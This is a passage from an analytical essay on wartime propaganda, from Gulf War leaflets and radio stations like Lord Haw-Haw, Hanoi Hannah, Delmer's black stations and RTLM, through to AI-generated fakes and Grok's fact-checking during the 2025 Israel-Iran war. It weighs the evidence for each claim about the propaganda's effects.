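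Some of the leaflets were meant to deceive. The Americans printed the badges of two army corps on some and dropped them along the Saudi border with Kuwait, to suggest that the main attack would come there. They floated others ashore in water bottles to suggest a landing from the sea. Sandler holds that the US Army has almost always told the truth in its battlefield propaganda, which is much truer of the surrender passes than of the leaflets in bottles.

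### Bombing by appointment

The coalition targeted six Iraqi infantry divisions with leaflets that named the unit and warned that it would be bombed. The first leaflets showed a B-52, warned the men that heavy bombing would begin the next day, and advised them to save themselves by heading for the Saudi border. The bombers came as announced. A day later, the coalition dropped new leaflets saying that it had kept its word and would bomb again the next day. The Americans had used similar warnings against Japan, and in Korea and Vietnam.

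The coalition used the Mongol method, but its leaflets also gave the timing of the attacks. It avoided the problem at Anzio because it was predicting its own actions, and the enemy could not shoot down its bombers. As in Khurasan, the attacks also persuaded people who had only witnessed them. Psywarrior's *Leaflets of Operation Desert Shield* describes an Iraqi officer who said he had surrendered because of the B-52s. When his interrogators pointed out that B-52s had never hit his unit, he replied that he had seen a unit they had attacked. American commanders did not use these leaflets in Afghanistan or Iraq after 2001, because they thought a picture of a B-52 suggested indiscriminate bombing.

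### What 250 prisoners said

When the ground attack came it lasted 100 hours, and 85,251 Iraqis surrendered. After the war the Americans asked about 250 prisoners about the messages they had received. Hosmer reports the answers:

| | Leaflets | Radio | Loudspeakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had come across the messages | 98% | 58% | 34% |
| Believed them | 88% | 46% | 18% |
| Said the messages influenced their surrender or desertion | 70% | 34% | 16% |

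Later accounts raised these numbers. Jones wrote in 1994 that 80 percent of the prisoners who heard the coalition's radio station had followed its instructions. By Hosmer's figures, 59 percent of listeners (34 of every 58) reported any influence, but 79 percent (46 of every 58) believed the broadcasts, so Jones may have counted belief as obedience. In 1997 he co-wrote an essay stating that 98 percent of all prisoners had seen or possessed leaflets and had followed the leaflets' instructions. Psywarrior's *Gulf War Facts on the Effectiveness of PSYOP*, which reproduces the essay, also puts the leaflets' reach at 98 percent of 300,000 troops. Both claims seem to be based on roughly 245 men who remembered seeing a leaflet.

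Even the original figures can't show how many Iraqis surrendered because of a leaflet. Most of the prisoners came from the front-line infantry, where leaflets fell most heavily, and the survey left out everyone who fought on, retreated or went home. The prisoners were also answering their captors, and a man who had decided to surrender for other reasons might have kept a pass as insurance. Above all, they had endured weeks of bombing, often on short rations, while the leaflets came down. The planners had timed some of the leaflets to arrive with the bombs, so a prisoner could not know what he would have done with only one of them. Finding out would have required comparing divisions that received leaflets with divisions that didn't but suffered the same bombing and hunger.

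Where the deserters went is a rough check on the leaflets' effect. Leaflets that named a destination directed deserters to Saudi Arabia. Several thousand Iraqis went there before the ground attack, while Hosmer estimates that as many as 160,000 deserted and went home. Leaflets may have helped persuade some of them that the war was lost, but the great majority did not go where the leaflets directed them. Jones nevertheless credits the messages with persuading about 44 percent of the Iraqi army to desert.

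Hosmer also compared the Gulf War with Korea and Vietnam. Enemy troops surrendered in large numbers when sustained attack had worn them down and left them short of food, and ground forces reached them before they could recover. Intense, well-made propaganda did not lead to mass surrender by itself. In Vietnam, the Americans also dropped leaflets, but communist units could usually slip away and rest, and few surrendered. Although the US Air Force paid for the study and a conclusion that favours bombing probably suited it, a comparison across three wars is better evidence than the opinions of 250 prisoners.

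A captured Iraqi brigadier said the leaflets threatened morale more than anything except the bombing. Their most plausible contribution, though, was to show soldiers who already wanted to surrender how to do it without getting shot, and to give them some reason to expect food and decent treatment afterwards.

### The price of a leaflet drop

Supplying the paper was easier than delivering the leaflets. The 29 million leaflets weighed 29 tons, or about a gram each, but dropping them required an air force, and Jones recalls that its commanders were at first reluctant to spare planes. The 1991 campaign needed about 650 soldiers, 110 sorties and two months, as well as air supremacy, which the coalition had won for other reasons.

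Hosmer puts the Iraqi force in and around Kuwait at no more than 400,000 men, so the coalition dropped roughly 70 leaflets for each of them. Some leaflets were never dropped. One American soldier joked to Psywarrior that of every ten million printed, "five million went into duffle bags" as souvenirs. Leaflets reached soldiers wherever planes could fly, and a soldier could keep one and reread it. Few got far beyond the battlefield, though the coalition dropped some on Baghdad before the war ended.

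The coalition waited from late August to December 1990 for permission to start its leaflet campaign. Once it had leaflets in stock, it could drop a new one within a day of a bombing, because it knew about the bombing in advance. Responding to an unexpected event took another print run and another flight.

A surrender pass needed a known source, because soldiers had little reason to trust an anonymous promise of safety. For other leaflets, the Allies sometimes gave a false source or none. Herz describes one, meant to pass as German, that showed a foreign labourer with a naked German woman. It was printed in four colours, which no underground press in Germany could have managed, and he thought any soldier who picked it up could tell where it came from.

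## Radio aimed at enemies and at one's own side, 1939 to 1994

From a transmitter on its own soil, a government could tell soldiers in the field and their families at home about the day's events that same evening, without sending planes over enemy territory. Unlike a leaflet, which fell on soldiers whether they wanted it or not, a broadcast reached only people who owned or shared a radio, found the station and chose to keep listening. To give people a reason to tune in, broadcasters offered dance music, jokes, news that the listeners' own side was withholding, and a presenter whose voice became familiar.

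Some wartime stations broadcast openly for the enemy, while others hid who ran them. In Rwanda in 1994, a station used the same methods to attract listeners and urged its own side to kill.

### Lord Haw-Haw's audience

William Joyce, an American-born fascist, left London for Berlin on 26 August 1939, and within weeks he was reading the news in English for German state radio. Jonah Barrington, the radio critic of the Daily Express, invented the name "Lord Haw-Haw" for a haughty voice he had heard on the German stations. Doherty, in *German Wireless Propaganda in English*, argues that British newspapers turned a series of minor announcers into one celebrity, and that Joyce was glad to take the title. According to Briggs (1970), Joyce was famous in Britain before the Germans let him write his own scripts.

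Joyce talked about slums, unemployment, rising food prices and the conquest of India, and he blamed the war on Jews and financiers. British newspapers and politicians had already made many of his complaints about British society. According to The Conversation's *Lord Haw-Haw*, Germany punished its own people for listening to foreign stations, with penalties from prison to execution, but Britain never banned the practice. General Pile, who commanded Britain's anti-aircraft defences, complained in December 1939 that his men gathered round the wireless when Haw-Haw came on. Afterwards they went back to their games without comment.

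The BBC, Britain's public broadcaster, tried to measure Joyce's audience. In April 1939 only 7 percent of a panel of its listeners made a point of listening to the German news in English. By January 1940 its researchers estimated that 16 million people heard its typical nine o'clock bulletin. If a talk followed, an estimated 7 million stopped listening to the BBC, and 6 million of them switched to Hamburg, the station that carried Joyce.

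Robert Silvey, who ran the research, completed a full report in March, using 34,000 interviews, 750 questionnaires and a special poll of 5,000 people. He concluded that at the end of January, out of every six British adults, one listened to Hamburg regularly, three occasionally and two never. Fox, in *Confronting Lord Haw–Haw*, gives the totals as 6 million regular and 18 million occasional listeners.

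These figures may be too high. Listening to Haw-Haw was fashionable, so Doherty suspects that some people claimed to have heard him when they hadn't. A wartime BBC monitor later told Doherty that the corporation had inflated the numbers to get more money, though he admitted this was only his opinion. But the BBC took the audience seriously enough to move some of its most popular entertainment to the slot after the nine o'clock news.

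Silvey's questionnaire listed possible reasons for listening to Haw-Haw. The most popular, which 58 percent chose, was that his version of the news was so fantastic that it was funny. Half chose that so many other people listened to him and talked about him, and 26 percent chose the hope of getting more news. Briggs treats the answers as people's own reasons, but Doherty shows that the question was about why people in general listened. This matters because respondents could have been hiding their own reactions. Mass-Observation, a group that recorded everyday opinion, found that many people who called Haw-Haw funny were privately uneasy about him.

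It is harder to say whether Joyce changed anyone's mind. Among listeners to Hamburg, 37 percent believed that Hitler had improved living conditions in Germany before the war, compared with 22 percent of non-listeners. But the listeners also supported rationing, which Joyce mocked, more than non-listeners did. They followed public affairs more closely and heard more BBC news. Silvey thought most of them would have held much the same views if Hamburg had never broadcast in English. Because they had chosen to listen, he could not separate Joyce's influence from the interests that had led them to tune in.

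Silvey also asked listeners which good points Hamburg had made. The most common answer, from 14.5 percent of them, was its description of British social conditions. Only 0.8 percent mentioned its claims about Jewish influence, although some may have been reluctant to admit they agreed. Joyce seems to have done best when he repeated complaints his listeners already had.

Haw-Haw never said many of the frightening things that people attributed to him. In June 1940 a court in Mansfield fined Sidney House, a labour exchange clerk, £10 for saying that Haw-Haw had threatened to put German troops in the local schools. The BBC's monitors, who transcribed the German broadcasts, found no such threat. House admitted that he had overheard the story from people passing his garden and had added Haw-Haw's name to give it more effect. Across the country, people claimed that Haw-Haw knew their town hall clock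 was running slow, which implied that he had local spies. The Ministry of Information's Anti-Lies Bureau collected hundreds of letters about such rumours, and Fox reads them as a sign of anxieties that people would not admit to pollsters. Joyce's influence on morale may therefore have been larger than Silvey's surveys suggest.

Joyce's regular audience fell by a third between the last week of January 1940 and the last days of February, before the fighting reached western Europe. On 10 May, when Germany invaded the Low Countries, 13.3 percent of the population was listening. Briggs argues that Joyce had gained listeners because people were bored, and lost them when the summer of 1940 brought danger.

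### Hanoi Hannah and Stars and Stripes

From 1965 to 1973, Trịnh Thị Ngọ broadcast to American troops on North Vietnam's state radio under the name Thu Hương, or "Autumn Fragrance". The soldiers called her Hanoi Hannah. She was the daughter of a Hanoi factory owner and had improved her English by watching Hollywood films. An American veteran told WRVO (2025) that he could hear her almost anywhere in South Vietnam and that nobody had forbidden him to listen.

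She played American songs between items about the war. One was the Animals' "We Gotta Get Out of This Place", which the US forces' own station had banned, according to North's *Voices from the Past* (1991). She also read out the names and home towns of Americans who had died.

Al-Marashi, in Business Day, mentions her lists of American casualties and locations, but not where she got them. Most of the information came from American publications. In an interview years later, she told North, who had covered the war for ABC News, that the station had Stars and Stripes, the US military's newspaper, flown in every day. She and her colleagues also used Time and Newsweek and intercepted American news agency reports. She read the names of the dead on Fridays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Hanoi Hannah’ Fondly Remembers Her Role*.

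Few soldiers knew this, and some concluded that she had spies everywhere. One veteran told North that she had promised an attack in honour of Ho Chi Minh's birthday, and that he then heard gunfire, the start of an assault on the air base at Da Nang. Another remembered her telling named soldiers that their girlfriends were sleeping with other men, days before the break-up letters arrived. She denied ever announcing an attack in advance. North, who had listened with the troops, noticed that stories about her knowledge grew with each telling. As with Haw-Haw's clocks, the listeners' own stories helped the propaganda.

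Many of the soldiers treated the programme as entertainment. When she named their unit, they cheered and threw beer cans at the radio. American prisoners in Hanoi had to listen, because their captors had put a speaker in every room, but the broadcasts did not always have the intended effect on them either. When the station played Petula Clark's "Downtown" to make them homesick, they danced and yelled for an hour.

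The most serious response North recorded came from Mike Roberts, a Black marine from Detroit. In the summer of 1967, soldiers and police were putting down riots there. Roberts said US forces radio gave no detailed account, while Hanoi Hannah knew which National Guard unit had gone in and what weapons it carried. She then asked Black soldiers why they were fighting in Vietnam when they had their own battle at home. Roberts felt for the people on the streets and thought the station had known more than it broadcast, but he didn't come to see Hannah as a friend.

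North concluded that she was most effective when she told the truth and the American station did not, but she often failed to tell the truth. The Los Angeles Times reports that the broadcasts announced the destruction of entire American divisions, and that even English-speaking North Vietnamese preferred the BBC or American stations for news of the war. She told North that she had urged soldiers to desert, but few if any defected, and Sandler found no documented case of enemy propaganda causing a defection. She also said that only one former American soldier had contacted the station after the war. North's interviews are good evidence of what veterans remembered and felt, but they cannot show that she changed how anyone fought.

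### Sefton Delmer's false German stations

Joyce and Trịnh Thị Ngọ spoke openly for their governments. Both sides in the Second World War also ran black stations, which misrepresented who was speaking. In February 1940 the Germans opened the New British Broadcasting Station, supposedly run by patriotic Britons who wanted peace. It signed off with a cracked record of "God Save the King". Later that year a presenter gave "first-aid advice" that mostly described horrible wounds. Only 38 percent of British listeners with suitable sets could pick the station up, and Briggs found no evidence that it ever had a wide audience.

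The British had more success with Sefton Delmer, who was born in Berlin to Australian parents and had worked there as a newspaper correspondent. In 1941 he launched the radio station Gustav Siegfried Eins for the Political Warfare Executive, Britain's secret propaganda department. The name is German phonetic code for "GS1", which meant nothing but sounded like a secret organisation's call sign.

Peter Seckelmann played the station's speaker, "the Chief", from a brick house in the English village of Aspley Guise. The Chief was supposedly an old-style Prussian officer, loyal to Germany and disgusted by Nazi party officials. He cursed Churchill in language no one would expect from a British station, then accused party men of being involved in corruption and sexual scandals while ordinary soldiers were dying. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, searched Germany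 for what it took to be a mobile transmitter.

This disguise mattered more than any single false story because it made hostile claims sound like complaints from a fellow German. A listener who would have dismissed a British attack on Nazi officials might accept the same attack from a man who plainly hated the British.

Delmer's staff disguised Soldatensender Calais, which began in 1943, as a German forces station, with dance music, sports results and news that soldiers wanted. It broadcast live from early evening until dawn. A young woman known to listeners as "Vicki" read genuine news, some of it from intelligence sources, along with invented items. Delmer summed up the method for his staff as "Cover, dirt, cover, cover, dirt, cover, dirt" (Smithsonian Magazine). "Cover" was material that a German station might have broadcast, and "dirt" was anything meant to damage morale.

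One piece of dirt was a warning about swindlers who preyed on soldiers being transferred from France to the Russian front. The warning seemed helpful, but it also suggested that transfers to Russia were common enough for criminals to make a living from them, and that Germans at home were cheating the men who fought. A soldier who checked the football scores and found them correct had more reason to trust the story about the swindlers, which he could not check. Unlike the defenders of Merv who exposed Baha al-Mulk's bluff, Delmer's listeners had no messengers to question.

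Most of the distortions were small. The station slightly exaggerated the speed of Allied advances, the scale of German losses and the severity of food shortages. Small exaggerations were less likely to contradict what a soldier already knew, which helped the station keep its audience. A large lie might have done more damage once, but it would have risked making listeners distrust the rest of the programme.

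According to OneTubeRadio, a radio hobbyist's blog, some captured Germans had known that the station was British but praised its cover because, if an officer walked in, they could say they had thought it was German. The false identity protected listeners as well as the sponsor, in a country where people could be executed for listening to enemy radio.

There is little direct evidence that the stations changed what Germans did. Smithsonian Magazine says they were by most accounts "insidiously effective" and that Hitler's high command repeatedly tried to block the signal. Like the German threats over surrender passes, these attempts show only that the German authorities were worried. Much of the story also comes from Delmer's memoirs, and only one recording of the Chief is known to survive.

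### RTLM and the killing in Rwanda

Al-Marashi's last example of radio is Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), which broadcast to Rwanda's Hutu majority and urged them to kill their Tutsi neighbours. His other examples, the Mongols, the leaflet writers, Joyce and Trịnh Thị Ngọ, all tried to weaken an enemy's will to resist. RTLM's main audience was its own side, so its broadcasts were propaganda but not a psychological operation under the definition set out earlier.

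Hutu extremists close to Rwanda's president founded the radio station RTLM in 1993. Its presenters won an audience with popular music, jokes and informal talk. After the president died in an attack on his plane on 6 April 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians killed at least half a million Tutsi in about a hundred days. RTLM's presenters called Tutsi cockroaches, named people to be hunted and told listeners where they might be hiding. Kofi Annan, then the UN secretary-general, said in 2004 that Rwanda's hate media had helped lay the groundwork for the genocide and then "actively participated in the extermination campaign", according to The Journalist's Resource.

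What RTLM's presenters said is not in dispute, but it doesn't establish how many people killed because of the broadcasts. Extremists might have listened because they were already willing to kill, so simply comparing listeners with non-listeners would have the same flaw as the BBC's comparison in 1940.

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott used Rwanda's hills to get round this problem. FM radio signals travel roughly in straight lines, so a ridge can block the signal to one village while a similar village nearby receives it clearly. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa 2009), an early draft of his study, describes these differences in coverage as "arguably exogenous", meaning unrelated to how willing the villagers already were to kill. He worked out which villages could receive RTLM and compared them with villages that could not. He measured participation by the number of people from each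 village whom Rwanda's community courts later prosecuted for genocide crimes.

The published version of *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10 percent of the overall violence, to the station. This implies a total of about half a million accused. The 10 percent is a share of participants, and the station's share of the deaths could be higher or lower.

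He also found that RTLM increased militia violence in villages near those that could receive it, and that these indirect effects caused more of the violence than the direct ones. People who heard the station may have recruited others nearby, or militias that formed in one village may have drawn in men from the next. In either case, RTLM's influence spread partly from person to person, as news of the Mongol massacres had.

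The political scientist Scott Straus had already challenged the popular view that Rwandans killed on orders broadcast by radio. In a 2007 article, he argued that RTLM did not cover much of the country, and that the regional spread of the violence did not match its coverage. Many of the most explicit calls to kill came after most of the killing was over. Most of the roughly two hundred convicted perpetrators Straus had interviewed said that officials, neighbours or armed groups recruited them face to face. He concluded that radio had some effect, mainly by encouraging hardliners and reinforcing what local leaders were telling people, but that it was not a primary cause of the genocide.

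Prisoners have reasons to blame pressure from others, and a man recruited by a neighbour might not know that the neighbour had been listening to RTLM. But Straus's evidence about timing and coverage does not depend on the prisoners' honesty. His conclusion is also more compatible with the later statistics than it may seem. If RTLM accounted for a tenth of the perpetrators, nine-tenths would have taken part without it. And if much of its effect spread through personal contact, many perpetrators would have been telling the truth when they said another person had recruited them.

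A later criticism is that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive RTLM, not who listened to it. Many households had no radio, people often listened in groups, and the government's own station was also on the air. If reception was only a rough guide to listening, the true effect of listening could be larger than the estimate. But if villages with a clear signal were also easier for militias to reach, the estimate could be too large, because some of the violence attributed to the radio would have resulted from the militias' easier access. Adjusting for location and terrain reduces this second problem but does not rule it out.

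The court records also have weaknesses, because prosecutions depended on witnesses and some communities had few survivors left to testify. In 2021 the economist Thorsten Rogall used the same kind of records to study militias, whose travel depended on roads and rain. He estimated that each additional militia member who reached a village led about seven more civilians to take part. This supports Straus's emphasis on in-person recruitment, though it does not show that RTLM had no effect.

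Despite these objections, the best-supported finding is that RTLM increased participation in some places. The 10 percent estimate is plausible, but it depends on the assumption that the hills affected violence only through their effect on radio reception. Comparing villages also cannot detect any influence RTLM had on the whole country at once, such as showing officials everywhere that the people in power wanted the killing. Al-Marashi is therefore right that radio helped incite the genocide, but his phrase "devastating effect" does not indicate how much of the killing would have happened without radio.

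### What broadcasters gained over leaflets

Radio could be very fast. On the evening of 16 March 1940, German planes raided the naval base at Scapa Flow in Scotland and killed the first British civilian to die in an air raid in that war. Germany broadcast its version in English to North America at 3.40 the next morning and to Britain at 10.15. The BBC had to wait for an Admiralty statement and did not report the raid until 1 pm. At 11.15 pm two and a half weeks later, Joyce told British listeners about Cabinet changes that the BBC was under orders not to report until midnight. Both delays were political, since the BBC could have broadcast just as quickly. Hanoi Hannah's casualty lists were much slower because she had to wait for the Americans to publish them.

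Broadcasters had to pay for a transmitter, a studio and staff, but each additional listener cost them nothing because listeners bought their own radios. Delmer ran the Chief's broadcasts with a few exiles in a country house, though Soldatensender Calais used one of the most powerful transmitters in Europe. Stations also needed new material every day, and Joyce's employers had a large organisation to produce it.

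Leaflets could also reach civilians, and Doherty notes that the British War Cabinet decided on the first day of the war to drop them on Germany. But aircraft had to carry them, whereas Joyce could speak to people in their homes from a studio in Germany. The size of his audience also counts against Al-Marashi's claim that AI videos cross borders in ways that earlier media could not. By the BBC's estimate, two-thirds of British adults listened to an enemy station at least occasionally in January 1940. Even if the true figure was half that, about 12 million people were hearing German propaganda. Radio did not cross every border equally well, because language, jamming, weak signals and the threat of punishment limited other stations.

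Governments could deny involvement with some stations more easily than others. Germany could not disown Joyce and did not want to, and Britain hanged him for treason in January 1946. The British government kept the records of Delmer's work secret for about fifty years, by which time exposure could do it little harm. RTLM was formally a private company, which gave the Rwandan government some distance from it. The disputed ownership of Explosive Media may do the same for Iran. RTLM's private status did not protect Ferdinand Nahimana, one of its founders, whom a UN tribunal convicted of inciting genocide. The appeal judges upheld that verdict in 2007.

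## Television in 1991 and faked war footage in 2025

In Business Day, Al-Marashi calls the Gulf War of 1991 the first major conflict broadcast on a 24-hour news cycle. CNN, an American cable channel that had carried news around the clock since 1980, became famous for its coverage of the first hours of the bombing. Three of its reporters, Bernard Shaw, Peter Arnett and John Holliman, described the attack from a hotel room in Baghdad. They had a telephone line but could not send live pictures, so the most famous broadcast of the "CNN War" was live audio.

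### Who supplied the pictures in 1991

The governments fighting the war controlled most of the pictures that did arrive. In Saudi Arabia, the US military escorted small groups of reporters, called pools, to see the troops. The pools had to share their reports and film with the rest of the press after military officers had reviewed them. In Baghdad, Iraqi censors vetted what Arnett said. Al-Marashi writes that the coverage was "invariably biased towards national interests", but Arnett does not fit that claim well, since an American senator called him an Iraqi sympathiser for staying in Baghdad.

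At briefings in Riyadh, American commanders showed footage from aircraft cameras in which crosshairs settled on a building just before it exploded. The recordings were real but misleading, because the briefings showed very little of the unguided bombing. According to US Air Force figures released after the war, guided weapons made up only about 7 percent of the bombs dropped, by weight.

Viewers also saw few of the dead. On 13 February American bombs killed more than 400 civilians in a shelter in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad. Iraqi officials let foreign crews film there, but Western broadcasters cut the worst of the footage. Two weeks later Kenneth Jarecke photographed an Iraqi soldier who had burned to death while trying to climb out of his truck. Military censors did not stop the picture, but editors at the Associated Press in New York withheld it from American newspapers. The Observer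 printed it in Britain.

The best-known false story of the war also spread without altered footage. On 10 October 1990, a fifteen-year-old girl who gave only her first name, Nayirah, told a group of American congressmen that she had seen Iraqi soldiers in a Kuwaiti hospital take babies out of incubators and leave them on the floor to die. She was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador to Washington. Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm, helped prepare her testimony, filmed the hearing and sent the film to television stations. The firm's client, Citizens for a Free Kuwait, got nearly all its money from the Kuwaiti government.

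President George H. W. Bush repeated the incubator story, and several senators cited it before the Senate voted 52 to 47 to authorise the war. Three changed votes would have defeated the resolution, but nobody has shown that the story decided any. Amnesty International endorsed the story but later withdrew its support for lack of evidence. The journalist John MacArthur revealed who Nayirah was in January 1992, ten months after the fighting ended. To judge her account, viewers needed to know her surname and who was paying the firm. Deepfake detection software would not have flagged the film, because she really did say those words.

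In the years after the war, politicians and journalists began to claim that live pictures could force governments to act, which they called the "CNN effect". They pointed to the protection of Kurdish refugees in northern Iraq in 1991 and the landing of American troops in Somalia in 1992, both of which followed harrowing coverage. In a 1995 study of Somalia, Steven Livingston and Todd Eachus found that most of the coverage came after officials in Washington had turned their attention to the country. Piers Robinson compared several crises in a 2002 book and concluded that coverage could sway a government that had not settled its policy, especially if reporters presented the victims sympathetically, but had little effect on leaders who had already decided.

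### Hyperreality before AI

Al-Marashi uses the French theorist Jean Baudrillard to explain what AI video does. In a book of 1976, Baudrillard sorted simulacra, or imitations, into three orders:

1. A counterfeit imitates an original, as stucco imitates marble.
2. A mass-produced object is one of a series of identical things. A real Lego brick is a good example, since no brick in the series is the original.
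3. A simulation comes from a model or code and has no original behind it. An AI-generated picture of a bombed street that never existed fits this order well, though Baudrillard was writing decades before anyone could make one.

Hyperreality results when people can no longer tell such simulations from reality. Baudrillard's best-known example was Disneyland. He argued that its open make-believe helps visitors believe that the America outside is real.

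In his summary, Al-Marashi defines simulacra as copies of "something that really exists", which leaves out the third order. He also describes that order as signs with no physical form, although Disneyland is a physical place.

Baudrillard applied the idea to war in three essays he published between January and March 1991. They argued in turn that the Gulf War would not take place, was not really taking place and had not taken place. *The Iran strikes are a video game now*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, explains that he meant television audiences were watching "war-processing in which the enemy only appears as a computerised target", not that no bombs fell. He also thought the fighting was too one-sided and too thoroughly planned to count as a war in the old sense.

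The philosopher Christopher Norris objected in 1992 that this meant giving up on finding out what had happened. The later evidence favours Norris, because the Air Force's bomb figures and MacArthur's reporting let people compare what they had seen on television with the facts, though only after the war.

War coverage may already have been hyperreal in 1991, but AI removed the need for a real event behind the footage. The selection of films shown in Riyadh misled viewers, but each film recorded a real bombing. By contrast, *US Military in Chaos as Trump Shares AI Video of Nonexistent Attack* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Trump posted an AI-generated video of an attack on Iran that had not happened, and that officials had to correct the record.

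PolitiFact had already found people passing off scenes from the military video game Arma as footage of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. But those people had to find a clip that looked close enough, whereas someone using an AI model can generate the scene they want.

Al-Marashi also cites Marshall McLuhan, whose work supports his argument less than he suggests. In *Understanding Media* (1964), McLuhan wrote that the "message" of a medium is the change it makes in the scale, pace or pattern of human life. Railways, for example, changed where people lived and worked, whatever the trains carried. By that definition, the message of AI video would be that people can make more videos, faster, rather than the crossing of borders that Al-Marashi names.

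Al-Marashi, who takes the idea of "cyberspace" from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*, also misdates the book to 1983. Gibson published it in 1984, but the error does not affect Al-Marashi's argument. Gibson had already used the word in his 1982 short story "Burning Chrome". Two Danish artists, Susanne Ussing and Carsten Hoff, had named their studio Atelier Cyberspace in the late 1960s, though they were not thinking of computer networks.

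### The fakes of the 12-Day War

When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, Factnameh expected the usual old pictures with new captions. At first it found none, because people in Tehran were posting so much real footage. The AI fakes came after Iran fired back. One of the first to spread was an aerial view of a ruined city that the Tehran Times, a newspaper affiliated with the Iranian state, posted as "Doomsday in Tel Aviv". It came from an Arabic-language TikTok account that regularly makes scenes of imaginary destruction. The British fact-checkers Full Fact traced footage of a ruined Tel Aviv to an Instagram account whose profile mentions artificial intelligence. The people who made these clips may not have meant to deceive anyone, but a newspaper could turn an open fantasy into a deepfake by presenting it as news.

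Al-Marashi's figure of 100 million views matches one in BBC Verify's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*, published during the war. BBC Verify's figure is the combined views of the three most viewed "fake videos" across several platforms. The article does not say that AI generated all three, so it does not fully support Al-Marashi's description of them as deepfakes.

Al-Marashi also seems to have combined two fakes about the F-35, Israel's most advanced fighter jet. One was an AI-generated image of an oversized jet lying in the desert among people as big as cars. The other was flight simulator footage of a jet being shot down. BBC Verify counted 21.1 million views of the footage on TikTok before the platform removed it, while he gives 23 million.

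*Everything Everywhere All at Once*, a study by Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, found the earliest version of the downed-jets story in a written claim on Press TV, Iran's state-funded English-language channel, within a day of the first Israeli strikes. Press TV cited an army statement, but its link led back to its own article. Over the next few days the story grew to include more jets, captured pilots and a promise to broadcast their confessions live. An analyst told BBC Verify that if all the clips had been real, Iran would have destroyed 15 percent of Israel's F-35s. According to Factnameh, Iranian state television withdrew the claim on 10 July and blamed it on a "Zionist psychological operation".

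Israel's supporters mostly recirculated old clips of protests in Iran, but they also shared an AI-generated video of a crowd in Tehran chanting "we love Israel". A more convincing fake appeared on 23 June, when Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran. CBS News reported that a video of an explosion at the prison gate was on X within minutes. Hany Farid, an expert on digital forgery at the University of California, Berkeley, thought someone had probably made it by feeding a still image into an AI tool. DW explained that news organisations fell for it because the prison really had been attacked. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later linked the video to a covert network that it thought was most likely run by an Israeli government agency or a contractor.

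The Evin video reached its audience faster than any of the wartime broadcasts of 1940, when Germany took hours to give its version of a raid on Scapa Flow. Fakes had also become much cheaper. Citizens for a Free Kuwait paid Hill & Knowlton more than $10 million for its whole campaign, while Factnameh says anyone with a smartphone can now make a convincing fake in minutes. Sponsors could also stay hidden. BBC Verify could not establish who ran Daily Iran Military, an X account with no obvious ties to the government that doubled its following to 1.4 million in the first week of the war.

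Iran's own media were slower to respond. Graphika studied nearly 58,000 articles that six outlets close to the Iranian state published between May and August 2025. Before the war, about 70 percent covered domestic matters such as sport and weather, and almost none promoted national unity or strength. During the war, about 90 percent covered the conflict. Six X accounts that posed as news services or military sources did not peak until 16 June, three days after the first strikes. Graphika concludes that the people behind this material had not expected a war. That is plausible, since Israel had also surprised Iran's armed forces, but three days is not a long delay. Press TV's false claim about the jets shows that a single outlet could react within a day, though the rest took longer to publish in volume. Explosive Media also started in June.

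### Asking Grok

Many users of X asked Grok, the platform's AI chatbot, whether what they were seeing was real. In *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council in Washington, examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the conflict from 12 to 15 June. Nearly half were about misinformation or checking claims.

The clearest test was an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which got 6.8 million views. Users asked Grok about it 353 times, and it replied 312 times. At first, 31 percent of its replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Some gave the opposite answer within the same minute, and others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Some replies also cited the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" in the video, although its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

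True reports could make these mistakes more likely. When users asked about a fake video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv, Grok found real news of Iranian strikes on the city and treated it as support for the video. Its answers about the airport improved after X attached a Community Note, a correction written and rated by volunteers, which Grok then cited 67 times. Al-Marashi writes that Grok failed to identify fabricated videos. It judged many of them correctly, but someone who asked only once could not tell whether the answer was right.

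Grok's record in the 2026 war was also mixed. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counts 560 replies between 28 February and 8 April in which Grok mentioned Factnameh, many of them about the school in Minab. ASL19 took this as a sign that fact-checkers can make chatbots more accurate, but it counted only replies that named its own fact-checkers. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* also reports that Grok misidentified old footage of an Israeli strike on Gaza as recent footage from Tehran.

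### Real footage that people called fake

Al-Marashi credits "legal scholars" with the phrases "liar's dividend" and "truth decay". He is right about "liar's dividend", which Chesney and Citron (2018) used in *Deep Fakes* to describe how deepfakes help liars avoid responsibility for things they really did.

The phrase "truth decay" comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Truth Decay* (Kavanagh and Rich, 2018) uses it for four trends in American public life: growing disagreement about facts, a blurring of fact and opinion, more opinion relative to fact, and less trust in sources that people once respected. In an interview with the News Literacy Project, Kavanagh credits the phrase to a colleague, Sonni Efron. The term covers much more than deepfakes, and two of the four trends had appeared in earlier periods of American history. Chesney and Citron also wrote of truth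 decay, which may explain why Al-Marashi pairs the two phrases.

Al-Marashi may have made the mistake his essay warns about by dismissing a real video as fake. His list of fabricated scenes from 2025, in Business Day, includes an Israeli attack on Tehran in which the blast craters a road junction and tosses cars about. That closely matches genuine footage of an Israeli attack near Tajrish Square, in northern Tehran, on 15 June, though he may have had another clip in mind. Iran said the strike killed 18 people. The 12-second clip, apparently from a traffic camera, shows one explosion in a building and another in the street, which throws waiting cars into the air. When it appeared in early July, some people said that it was AI-generated, according to Sinaiee (2025), in *New Tehran blast video emphasizes Israeli war's civilian toll*. BBC Persian confirmed that it was real in *What do we see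 in the new video of the Israeli attack* (2025), by comparing it with pictures taken just after the attack and during the repairs. Factnameh also judged it genuine.

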